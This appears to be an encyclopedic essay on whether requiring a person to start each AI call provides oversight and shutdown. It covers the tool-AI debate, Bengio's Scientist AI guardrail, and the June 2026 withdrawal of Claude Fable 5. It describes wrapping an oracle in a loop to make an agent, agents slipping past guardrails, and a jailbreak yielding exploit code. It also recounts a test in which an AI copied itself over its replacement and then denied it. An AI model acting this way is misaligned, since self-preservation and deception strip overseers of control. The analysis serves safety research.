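# Human initiation of each AI call as a means of oversight and shutdown

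## The claim that an AI which runs only when asked is easier to govern

Under human initiation, an AI system works only when a person asks it to and stops once it has answered. Chatbots are the most familiar example. Some writers on AI safety consider this arrangement, or something close to it, a safeguard because a person decides on every use and can shut the system down by not making another request. Critics reply that the safeguard disappears once someone writes a short program to make the requests. The dispute goes back to at least 2011 and has mattered in practice since companies began selling AI systems that work for hours on one instruction.

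A woman asks the simplest kind of chatbot to convert a bread recipe from cups to grams. Until she presses send, the model is a large file of numbers on the servers of a provider, the company that hosts the model and answers or refuses calls to it. Those servers may be busy with other customers, but they compute nothing for her. When she presses send, the application sends her text to the provider, the model produces a reply piece by piece, and the computation ends after a few seconds. The exchange leaves a transcript but doesn't change the numbers in the file. Nothing more happens in that conversation unless she writes again, in which case the application sends the earlier text along with her new question, because the model kept none of it.

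A *request* is an instruction from a person that starts an AI system working, as hers did. A *model call* is one pass in which a model receives an input and returns an output. Her request caused one call, but a request may cause thousands. A *run* is everything the system does between a request and the moment control returns to the person. Her run took a few seconds, though some take days. A system is *off by default* if it computes nothing until someone or something calls it, and stops computing when it has answered.

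Human initiation is easy to confuse with *human review*. Initiation is a person's decision to send the request that starts a run, while review is a person's examination of what the system did or proposes to do. If the woman copies out the gram figures without checking them against her kitchen scales, she has initiated the run but not reviewed the answer. Clicking "OK" on something unread does not count as review either.

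An *automated caller* is a program, schedule or other AI system that sends calls without a person deciding on each one. A script that sent the recipe question every morning at nine would set off the same computation on the same servers as a person typing it. Nothing in how the model is built requires a person to send the call.

### The argument and the conditions it needs

According to this argument, the system computes nothing between calls, so all its effects on the world come from calls. A person decides whether to make each call, knowing how the last answer turned out. To stop the system, people only have to stop calling it. Nobody has to find a running process, gain access to it or overcome any resistance from it.

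The AI is idle between calls because of how it is built, but a person decides on each call only because people happen to use it that way. This can change without anyone modifying the model. Stated in full, the argument needs six conditions.

1. A person sends each call. If an automated caller sends them, the decision before each use is gone, though the model works exactly as it did.
2. Each call does little. Someone who asks for a recipe conversion knows roughly what she is setting in motion. Someone who tells a system to tidy up a company's files has made one decision about thousands of acts that she could not list beforehand.
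3. Someone reviews the result before the next call. Otherwise each new decision rests on no more knowledge than the one before it.
4. The sender means no harm. A fraudster's request passes through a human decision too, namely the fraudster's.
5. Answers do not drive later requests. Where the answers influence whether people ask again, and for what, part of the deciding has moved from the person to the system.
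6. Nothing keeps running afterwards. A call that leaves behind a scheduled task, or a copy of the software on another machine, has not ended when the reply ends.

The argument also combines two benefits, though a system can have one without the other. One is oversight, in that a person decides before each use. The other is shutdown, in that the system goes idle by default. Suppose a program queries a model once an hour through the night to sort incoming mail. No person decides on any of those calls, but the model is idle for most of every hour, and deleting the schedule stops it for good. A controller in a chemical plant might have oversight without default shutdown. It runs day and night but opens a valve only after an operator agrees, so a person decides on every act, but the controller keeps running until someone turns it off.

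Requiring a person to start each call helps with oversight if each call does only a small amount of work and someone reviews the results. Shutdown doesn't depend on review, because people can simply stop making calls, but it fails if something keeps running after the call or an automated program keeps sending new ones. Neither works against a malicious user, who approves of what he has started and doesn't want to stop. The provider then has to stop him, which it can do by refusing his calls.

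### How much happens between looks

A simple multiplication shows how far a run can get from the person who started it:

unseen actions = actions per hour × hours until a person looks

An AI system that takes 60 actions an hour will take 2 actions unseen between checks if someone looks every two minutes, and 480 if no one looks for eight hours. A single request can start either run. Requiring a human to make that request doesn't limit the time between checks unless the system stops and hands back control after each step.

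The number of actions an AI takes between checks rises in proportion to its speed and to the number of runs one person supervises. If the system becomes ten times faster, a person who wants to keep that number at 2 has to look every 12 seconds, which no one can do for a whole working day. If she supervises ten runs at the original speed and gives each two minutes, she gets back to each run every 20 minutes, by which time it has taken 20 actions.

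The product is only a crude count of actions, so a system that reads 480 files scores the same as one that reads 479 and deletes a database. The calculation also assumes that a person who looks at the output actually examines it. If they only glance at the screen and click on, the time since the last examination should continue to accumulate.

### The tool AI debate, 2011 to 2019

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected superhuman AI to be dangerous and wanted to work out how to build a "friendly" one. He discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who sympathised with it. Their published transcript and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011) cover much of the argument that others would have over the next eight years.

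Karnofsky thought that a machine able to calculate the consequences of different actions could report them instead of acting on them. On 13 May he wrote this as a two-line program, in which the first line computes a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and the second prints it. Two days later he compared it to Google Maps, which returns a route when the user names a destination and another when the user changes a constraint, but never drives the car.

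Tallinn had already objected in the email that prompted Karnofsky's two-line program. He wrote that such an oracle is inherently unstable because someone might connect a trivial "master" program to it, on purpose or through a bug. The master program has a measurable goal, and it repeatedly asks the oracle which packets of data to send over the internet to best serve that goal, then sends them. Tallinn's example of a goal was minimising the oxygen in the atmosphere. Each call is as passive as a query about a route. The oracle has no goal and no means of acting, and the master program has almost no intelligence, but together they form a powerful optimiser that no person is steering. Today's AI *agents* are models with tools that run on this kind of loop, in which a program calls the model repeatedly, each time with the results of the last action.

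Karnofsky largely accepted that a main loop would be easy to add, but he doubted that people would be tempted to add one before they were confident it was safe. When Tallinn asked him on 25 May whether adding the loop would be rather trivial, he answered "Probably though not definitely", with the reservation that a program that merely sends packets might achieve less than a well-funded human being. He had written that no reasonable person would be tempted to hook up a car to Google Maps, and in June he added that people do not connect software to an acting agent until they are very confident that it is safe. Tallinn expected the opposite, because groups with competing systems would be under enormous pressure to cut the time a system sits unused, such as the wait for the next human interaction. Karnofsky granted the pressure but thought it hardly relevant, since the first reckless owner to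 switch on such a system would probably have won already.

By late June Tallinn had summarized Karnofsky's view as three claims that all had to be true: the first machine with general intelligence would be an advice-giver like this one, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create a machine of another kind. He put the chance of all three below 10 per cent based on the number of claims alone, and probably below 1 per cent after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky accepted the summary as close enough and said they disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy and how people would use such a system.

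Events have supported Tallinn on that last point. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on AI risk, notes that the laboratories are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The site advocates a position on AI risk, but few people in the industry would dispute this claim.

By May 2012 Karnofsky had turned his side of the exchange into a public criticism of the institute, and a reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In it, a tool is instructed to calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data it already has, and then summarise the calculation for the user. An agent is instructed to make the same calculation and then execute the action. Karnofsky adds that a tool has no overall quantity to maximise and therefore no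 reason to trick anyone.

This definition does not depend on who starts the calculation. A system that carries out one action after a person starts it once counts as an agent, while a route planner that a timer queries every minute is still a tool. The pseudocode that Karnofsky had sent to Tallinn does begin with the user's input and end with a report, but only because the software he had in mind usually works that way. His safety case rests on the tool displaying its answers and having no driving goal. One commenter under the repost came closer to the idea of human initiation, describing a tool as a decision procedure that takes a new set of inputs each time someone runs it.

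Another commenter joked about a user who asks for peace on earth. The program reports an action that consists of pressing Enter, and two years later only crickets and sunshine remain. A person made the request and pressed the key, but the call was not limited to a small effect and nobody meaningfully reviewed it.

Karnofsky recognized some of this himself. He told Tallinn that the system would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, but safe with a well-meaning one who accepted checks from other people. He also expected human review to decrease with experience. His 2012 essay suggests that developers could let a tool skip particular steps of human review when it collects data, once those steps had proved reliable.

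In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) answered for the institute that the problem lay in the calculation itself. He argued that "describe the consequences to the user" sounds harmless in English but less so as mathematics. The program would have to model the user, predict how well the user's beliefs will match reality after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. The user often could not check the result either. If the program outputs a DNA sequence and a prediction that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to verify even that the protein folds as predicted.

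Requiring answers that people can understand creates its own problems. In an example Yudkowsky takes from a commenter, a patient makes a single call to a program, asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program gives a short, perfectly intelligible answer, that he will certainly die soon. He then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally advises people and leaves them to act. Computers reallocate memory without showing a pop-up window, cars adjust their fuel mix unprompted, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software they interact with and forget the rest, most of which runs without human advice because that advice is too expensive or adds too little. Yudkowsky admitted that he had tried to describe precisely what is gained, and how much, when a person approves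 a machine's suggestion, but had not got far.

These objections weaken the case for oversight much more than the case for shutdown, because a system that gives a ruinous answer still stops afterward. Shutdown is at risk only if the system acts on the outside world while it is computing. Tallinn had raised that possibility in the first phone call, when he asked what would keep a machine from turning the planet into computing hardware to work out its answer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, quotes a more developed version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a program searching for a solution finds a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt. No one in the debate offers evidence that a real system does this while answering a question. It remains a hypothesis about much more capable machines, and it requires the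 program to have some channel to the outside while it computes.

Gwern's own argument is mostly economic. He too defines a tool AI by its lack of actuators and its reliance on people, who approve and carry out whatever it suggests. He applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slow steps of a process cap the gain from speeding up the others. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time in each cycle, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half of a trading program's delay, so the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

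The incentive to remove the person grows as the system gets faster. Suppose the system takes a minute to act and a person takes a minute to review each action. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If the system's time per action falls to six seconds, each cycle takes 66 seconds with the person and 6 without, so removing the person makes the process eleven times as fast.

Besides speed, Gwern points to the history of "advanced chess", in which people compete with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, the human partners picked among moves the machine proposed. From about 2007, human errors, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and the people ended up preparing openings. He reports similar pressure in the American drone programme, where operators were gradually becoming rubber stamps,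 and he expects users of any tool to check it less as they trust it more.

Gwern's economic argument weakens the case for human initiation less than it first appears to. By Amdahl's law, a person who has to act in every cycle slows the whole system. A person who starts an eight-hour run and reads the result the next morning adds almost no delay, so competition gives companies little reason to remove her, though it does give them a reason to lengthen the run. If Gwern is right about the economics, human initiation may well survive in form but lose the small steps and the review that gave it its value. The other half of his essay argues that systems which choose their own data and computing time will be more intelligent than systems which do not. Much of that choosing happens within a single call or during training, and a model that does it can still be idle between calls.

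Gwern's other objection uses Karnofsky's own favourite example, Google Maps. Drivers follow the routes it gives them, which changes the traffic, which changes the next routes. He assumes that Google constantly tests variations on its users to increase their use of the product. Together with its users, the service starts to resemble an agent pursuing web traffic, even though a driver requested each route. The post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a related conclusion by considering how plans are made. Anyone who asks an AI for the best plan has one uniquely effective resource, the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to put the AI to work as an agent. The user would then send the next request voluntarily, but on the AI's advice.

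K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI will consist of many services that perform tasks for clients, and that services typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Developers limit each task's purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects. A translation service works within such limits however much it knows about the world. In terms of the six conditions, Drexler relies on calls that do little and leave nothing running.

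Drexler does not rely on a human caller. For him, a client may be another computational process, and he expects services to routinely call other services. This makes Tallinn's loop much less shocking, since machine-to-machine calls are ordinary engineering here and each one is bounded. But the loop is still a problem. Drexler himself says that human organisations or AI agents that use bounded services may aggressively pursue power and resources. A client with an open-ended goal can string together any number of bounded calls, and limiting each call does not limit their combined effect.

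Drexler also has a partial reply to the economic argument. He distinguishes three roles for people. They can participate in a process, which can slow it down; guide it by setting objectives and assessing results; or monitor it for trouble so that someone can intervene. Guidance and monitoring need not delay the process. However, he makes this case for basic AI research and explicitly excludes applications that act on the world, which are the main source of worry. More generally, he expects competition in markets and on battlefields to push tactical control towards machines. He thinks people will keep strategic decisions, because more is at stake, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice.

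When language models arrived, Drexler restated the proposal for them under the name "open agencies". Goals come from outside as prompts, generative models produce a variety of plans on request, most of which are discarded, and separate agents carry out the selected steps under schedules and budgets. No one in the debate comes closer to making the request itself part of the safety case, since a system that receives its goal with each prompt has no standing goal to defend between prompts. Even so, the proposal relies mostly on independent critics to compare the plans and on monitoring of what the agents then do. Yoshua Bengio's later design, Scientist AI, relies more on starting fresh with each question.

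## Scientist AI: a design that starts afresh with every question

A chatbot's model is idle between calls because engineers found this a convenient way to serve many customers. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to build a system that starts afresh with every question because he thinks it would be safer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues published the plan in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They fear that AI systems with goals will resist being switched off, because a system that is off cannot achieve its goals. Their alternative, Scientist AI, only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Bengio has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

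The system has two parts. The world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each one a weight. A theory gains weight by fitting the data and loses weight by being long: each extra bit of description halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The inference machine answers questions. It takes a question X, including any background the user supplies, and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. In principle it averages over all the theories:

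P(Y given X) = sum over theories of (weight of theory × probability of Y given X under that theory)

Suppose two theories of a disease fit the data. In the first, which has a weight of 0.8, a virus causes the disease and a drug has a 10 per cent chance of working. In the second, which has a weight of 0.2, the cause is a faulty gene and the drug has a 60 per cent chance. The drug's overall chance of working is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20 per cent. Real questions involve far too many theories to add up this way, so a neural network learns to approximate the result.

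### No memory between questions

Bengio and his co-authors think an agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals to be dangerous. A goal is an arbitrary choice, since an agent could equally well prefer the opposite outcome, and they argue that the agent has to store that choice to keep pursuing it. They therefore design Scientist AI without that storage. Its output depends only on the current query, so identical queries get the same result. Any working memory the network needs to get through a long input starts blank with each query.

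The chatbot that converted the bread recipe also kept nothing between calls. The proposal adds a rule that the software around the model should not put old answers and new observations into the next question.

As a result, there is nothing to shut down between questions. No process is running that could pursue a goal, find out that someone plans to retire the system, or do anything about it.

*AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) describes a staged test by Apollo, a group that studies deception in AI. An AI read in its input files that a new version would replace it. It planned to copy itself over the new version, ran the command to do so, and claimed not to know what had happened when a human asked. Each step depended on the one before, so a system that forgets what it has read after each question cannot carry such a plan forward. Scientist AI also cannot run commands.

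But forgetting between questions doesn't remove tendencies that the system acquired in training, because its weights stay the same. A predictor that had learned to understate a certain danger would understate it every time it was asked, even with no memory of its earlier answers.

LawZero's formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), accordingly relies mainly on training. It treats statelessness as a further mitigation against strategies that need to carry something from one query to the next. The training process never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world after people use its answers, so it doesn't push the predictor to steer events. The training data also presents most text as "this person claimed X" instead of as fact, so that the system learns to explain what people say without imitating them or adopting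 their drives.

Their central theorem puts a ceiling on the risk:

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given score on the training objective, measured before training. C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in 10,000. The theorem doesn't show that either number is small. To support that, the authors argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that nothing in training favours those errors over others. This premise is plausible, but experiments would have to support it.

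### How a user could turn the predictor into an agent

The 2025 proposal includes instructions for defeating it. To convert Scientist AI into an agent, Bengio and colleagues write, one could feed its outputs and new observations back into the next query. Someone might even do this inadvertently. A short program is enough:

1. Write down a goal and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. Ask the predictor, for each of several possible actions, how likely that action is to achieve the goal given the record.
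3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the record and return to step 2.

This is close to the master program that Tallinn described in 2011. The predictor still retains nothing after each answer, but the record now serves as its memory. To stop the system, someone has to find and stop the program, which may have started others by then. Refusing to answer the program's queries would also work, unless the program's owner has a private copy of the predictor.

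Under the Scientist AI proposal, a second copy of the system examines questions and answers, and withholds any answer whose estimated risk of harm is too high. The proposal also calls for laws and treaties, on the grounds that technical measures alone can't deal with misuse. The second copy is a real obstacle to misuse only when people reach the predictor through a provider. Bengio warned in a talk that people who download an open model can delete the lines of code that contain its safety conditions. The 2026 safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

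Bengio now plans to build such an agent. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Rob Wiblin raised the criticism that anyone could turn the oracle into an agent by asking it which action would achieve a goal. Bengio agreed that this works. He said that an agentic Scientist AI is the next step in his research after the guardrail, because the world is demanding agents, and conceded that his earlier emphasis on non-agentic systems could have been clearer.

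In his version, the predictor would estimate the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. It would also estimate how reliable its answer is, and reject questions it couldn't answer reliably. If this works, the agent will be safe because the predictions are honest. Starting afresh will contribute little to its safety, because an agent working through a task needs a record of its earlier steps.

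### Asking about a world in which the AI has no effect

Predictions can change what they predict even when no program acts on them. Suppose all of a bank's depositors consult the same system. If it gives the bank a 90 per cent chance of failing this week, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it gives 2 per cent, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either answer looks accurate afterwards, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the system should return, and whatever does determine it also decides whether the bank fails.

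Bengio and his co-authors suggested in 2025 that users ask about a hypothetical world in which the AI's answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. In that world, the bank's prospects depend on its loans and whatever else worries its depositors, so the question has a single right answer.

They use the same device to answer the objection that a question can leak context to a stateless system. A query that names the system, gives the date and describes yesterday's argument about replacing it contains much of what a record of past sessions would. If training had produced a hidden agent, it might work out its situation from such clues and resume an old plan. They advise against mentioning the AI in the question. Where that isn't possible, the question should state that the AI has no connection to the outside world.

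The training objective does not constrain the system's answer when a question assumes a hypothetical world that contradicts what the system has learned. The probability of Y given X is the probability of X and Y together, divided by the probability of X. If X is such a world, its probability is zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. This restores the freedom that the safeguard should remove. The design would reject questions whose premises are impossible or nearly so, and a second copy of the system would judge whether showing people the answer could cause harm.

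The safeguard also works better on self-fulfilling predictions than on hidden agents, because an honest predictor will accept a question's premise and reason from it, while a hidden agent that had worked out its real situation would have no reason to do so. Even from an honest predictor, a depositor may not want the hypothetical answer, since she has to decide what to do in a world where everyone has read the forecast.

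In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues handle this last problem differently. They treat the release of each possible answer as an action and have the predictor work out what would follow. If several answers would each come true once released, separate code chooses among them by a written rule. The choice still affects the world, but people can read the rule and object to it.

### The guardrail, which a machine calls

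Scientist AI's first intended job is to check the actions of other AI systems. Bengio argues that judging whether an action would do harm takes only a prediction, so the system doing it doesn't need goals of its own. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. In the 2025 design, the guardrail estimates the probability that the patch violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and blocks the patch if that probability is above a threshold. The 2026 version compares the odds of harm if the output goes ahead with the odds if the system withholds it. If the patch would raise the chance of an outage from 1 to 2 per cent, the odds would slightly more than double, so the system would block the patch if its threshold were a doubling of the odds.

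An agent left to work overnight may send the guardrail hundreds of such queries. The guardrail answers each one from scratch and then goes idle, as intended, so it is still stateless. But the agent's software sends the queries automatically, and a person initiated only the request that started the agent the evening before.

The loss matters less here than elsewhere because the calls exist to restrain the agent, so more calls mean more checks on it. The plan also keeps people involved, since the guardrail can pass doubtful cases to a human, who would review only the few actions it had selected.

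People can shut down the guardrail by not calling it, but it is the agent that they will want to shut down. If the agent's software treats a missing verdict as permission, switching off the guardrail makes the whole system more dangerous, so the software has to treat a missing verdict as a refusal. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this by letting a withheld answer trigger a safe fallback, but that protection comes from the surrounding code and not from the predictor's lack of memory.

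A check without memory is also poorly suited to harm that builds up over many steps. Copying a customer file and opening a connection to an outside server may each be routine, but together they can amount to theft. The caller therefore has to send the agent's history along with each proposed action. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's statement accompanying the safety case, one of its directors describes the system as analysing the history of other AI systems as well as their actions. Such a history would presumably show which earlier actions the guardrail had blocked, so the next query would include its past outputs. This channel is narrow, at one verdict per action, but it is hard to keep context out of the query when the guardrail needs that context to judge the action.

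The 2025 paper also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. In the podcast, Bengio added that a clever agent could otherwise find proposals that the guardrail misjudges, just as users find phrasings that get past a chatbot's safety training. His remedy is again for the predictor to reject questions when its own estimate is unreliable.

### What LawZero had built by late 2026

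LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia for training and testing core components at scale. Two months later, the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million. The money will pay for more researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

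By then LawZero had published mostly theory. The safety case states what the software that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but contains no finished algorithm for it, and LawZero describes experiments to test the paper's assumptions as future work. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers, including a non-technical overview of Scientist AI and a study of whether existing language models can detect tampering with their internal activity, but no released system.

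The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* says the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. The 2025 paper suggested adapting ordinary language models for this in the short term and training a full Scientist AI from scratch later. A guardrail adapted this way could still start afresh with every query, but it would lack the special training that the 2026 safety case depends on. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

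## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: stopping a model by refusing calls

LawZero has released no system that could be withdrawn, but Anthropic, an American AI company, withdrew its newest model, Claude Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. It had released the model three days earlier to what it said were hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic stopped answering calls to the model, which didn't require reaching users' computers or finding out what they were using it for. By late that evening, its customers could no longer use the model.

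### From release to restoration

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, ran with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check an exchange and block it when it looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners who defend software against attack.

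The fullest account of the next few days, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), relies largely on unnamed sources. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government called the company and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe.

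Fable was still running when the 90 minutes ended. Anthropic received a written order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m., roughly nine hours after the phone call and four and a half hours after the written order.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from a copy that Bloomberg News had seen. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but it did not require Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone.

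Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider can see which account a call comes from and, roughly, which country, but that doesn't distinguish an American from a French colleague at the next desk who uses the same company account. Since the order took effect immediately, Anthropic refused all calls to Fable 5. Its other models stayed available.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, and the company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft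 clouds as quickly as possible.

### The government's ground and Anthropic's objections

The government never published the letter. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relays a Reuters report that the letter cited a risk of exploitation by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will end up with foreign military intelligence. Neither ground shows what officials thought Fable could do for foreign military intelligence that other models could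 not.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and, as the company understood it, amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that no company could release a new model if officials recalled models over every finding of this size.

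Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta and received the Amazon report from Anthropic, also told Axios that the government's response went far beyond the report's contents. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access when officials first raised it. An official added that other models did not reach Mythos's level, and that future models at that level would have to go through the administration first.

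The secret process also involved little review. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The government's legal theory applied export controls to calls to the model. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In June, however, it treated remote access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown calls this novel and notes that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. If the department's interpretation stands, a provider needs permission for each foreign user whose calls it answers, and the government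 can stop a model without touching the machines it runs on.

### Why refusing calls stops every use at once

Fable's weights, the numbers that make up the model, sit on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. A law firm's drafting tool and an agent on a programmer's laptop both send text to those servers and wait for a reply. When the servers refuse these calls, the model doesn't run for anyone. Nobody has to find an agent to interrupt it halfway through a long run. It gets an error message instead of its next step, even if the person who started the run has forgotten about it.

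Refusing calls to a model stops the model, but the program around it keeps running. The law professor Oren Perez (2026) distinguishes between the two in *The Law of Stop*. When a model is asked to send an email, it only writes a request to send it, and the program with access to the email account sends it. After a call is refused, that program can still carry out instructions it has already received, retry every minute, or send the same text to another model. While Fable was unavailable, its users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 and continue the same activity.

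Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Suppose a lawyer using one of these tools finds an invented precedent in a draft and stops using the tool. She sends no more requests herself, but her colleagues' requests continue, and so does any scheduled job she set up and forgot to delete.

Legion, as the *deployer* (the company that builds someone else's model into its own product), can go further and disconnect the model from its tools. That stops all of Legion's customers from using the model through those tools, while other companies' products keep calling it.

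Only Anthropic, as the provider, can stop everyone by refusing to answer.

The lawyer's decision has little effect on the model as a whole. If 200 million people each sent five requests a day, to use invented numbers, her abstention would remove five requests out of a billion. All 200 million would have to abstain to stop the model this way, including those who make money from it and those who disagree that anything is wrong. The claim that people can shut down an AI by not calling it therefore applies to each person's own use but hardly to the system as a whole. In June one company stopped the whole system by refusing requests, though its customers kept sending them.

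Anthropic's refusal of calls depended on two of the properties in the original argument. The model was idle between calls, so it had no other activity to shut down, and every copy in use was on a server where Anthropic could have calls refused. The refusal did not depend on human initiation, and would have worked equally well if automated callers had sent every call to Fable.

A provider can also refuse only some calls, by closing a single account or by blocking individual calls based on their content, as Fable's classifiers did from the start. Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier which, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. It addresses the government's reported worry much more directly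 than a nationality check would have, because a spy can have any passport but can't use the jailbreak without including it in a call. However, Anthropic could refuse all calls within an evening, while the new classifier was in place only when the model returned almost three weeks later.

### What the refusal cost

The order was aimed at foreign intelligence services, but it cut off people who were defending against them. Mythos 5's users, who had access specifically for defensive work, lost it for at least two weeks. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to both versions while evaluating them. Axios reported that the loss of access stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

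Legion sued the government on 23 June. It is an American company, but its software team includes Canadians working from Canada. It told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and argued that AI was advancing so fast that a company could never catch up after a suspension.

Legion made these claims as a plaintiff trying to persuade a judge to suspend the order, and it could still use Anthropic's older models throughout. Its claim that it lost competitive ground is easier to believe than its claim that it faced ruin within two weeks. For other users, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the blackout as unprecedented and deeply jarring for developers and early adopters, but didn't quantify the damage. The evidence shows that the withdrawal disrupted people's work, but not how much work they lost.

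Such losses also affect whether anyone will stop a model this way again. A company that has built its product on a model will press the provider to keep answering calls, and the provider loses revenue with every call it refuses. Fable had been public for only three days. After a year, far more businesses would have depended on it, and an official with the same evidence might have hesitated longer.

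### What the refusal could not reach

The withdrawal did not undo anything Fable had done before Friday evening. Code it had written remained in its users' products. If somebody had used the jailbreak on Thursday to find a flaw in a bank's software, that person still knew about the flaw on Saturday.

An abrupt stop can also cause harm. Perez compares agents to chemical plants, where cutting the power at the wrong moment may cause the explosion operators wanted to prevent, so the law requires trained staff to shut the plants down in a set order. An agent that loses its model while moving records between two databases may leave the records split between them. Perez adds that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent messages, each of which somebody has to deal with.

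The largest gap concerns models that have no provider. Some companies publish the weights of their models, and anyone with suitable hardware can download such an *open-weight* model and run it privately. The developer can take the file off its website, but every existing copy keeps working. A user can still stop asking, and a deployer can still disconnect the model. A cloud company can cut off customers who run it on rented machines, if it knows what they are running. But no one can refuse the calls to a copy on somebody's own computer. Bengio warns that people can strip the safety conditions out of an open model. Downloading the model also puts it beyond the reach of a provider's shutdown.

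This gap was relevant even in June. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that matched Fable's results in Anthropic's tests, and Moonshot has published the weights of other Kimi models. If those tests are right, anyone with a downloaded model of similar strength could have found the same vulnerabilities throughout the nineteen days when Fable was unavailable.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

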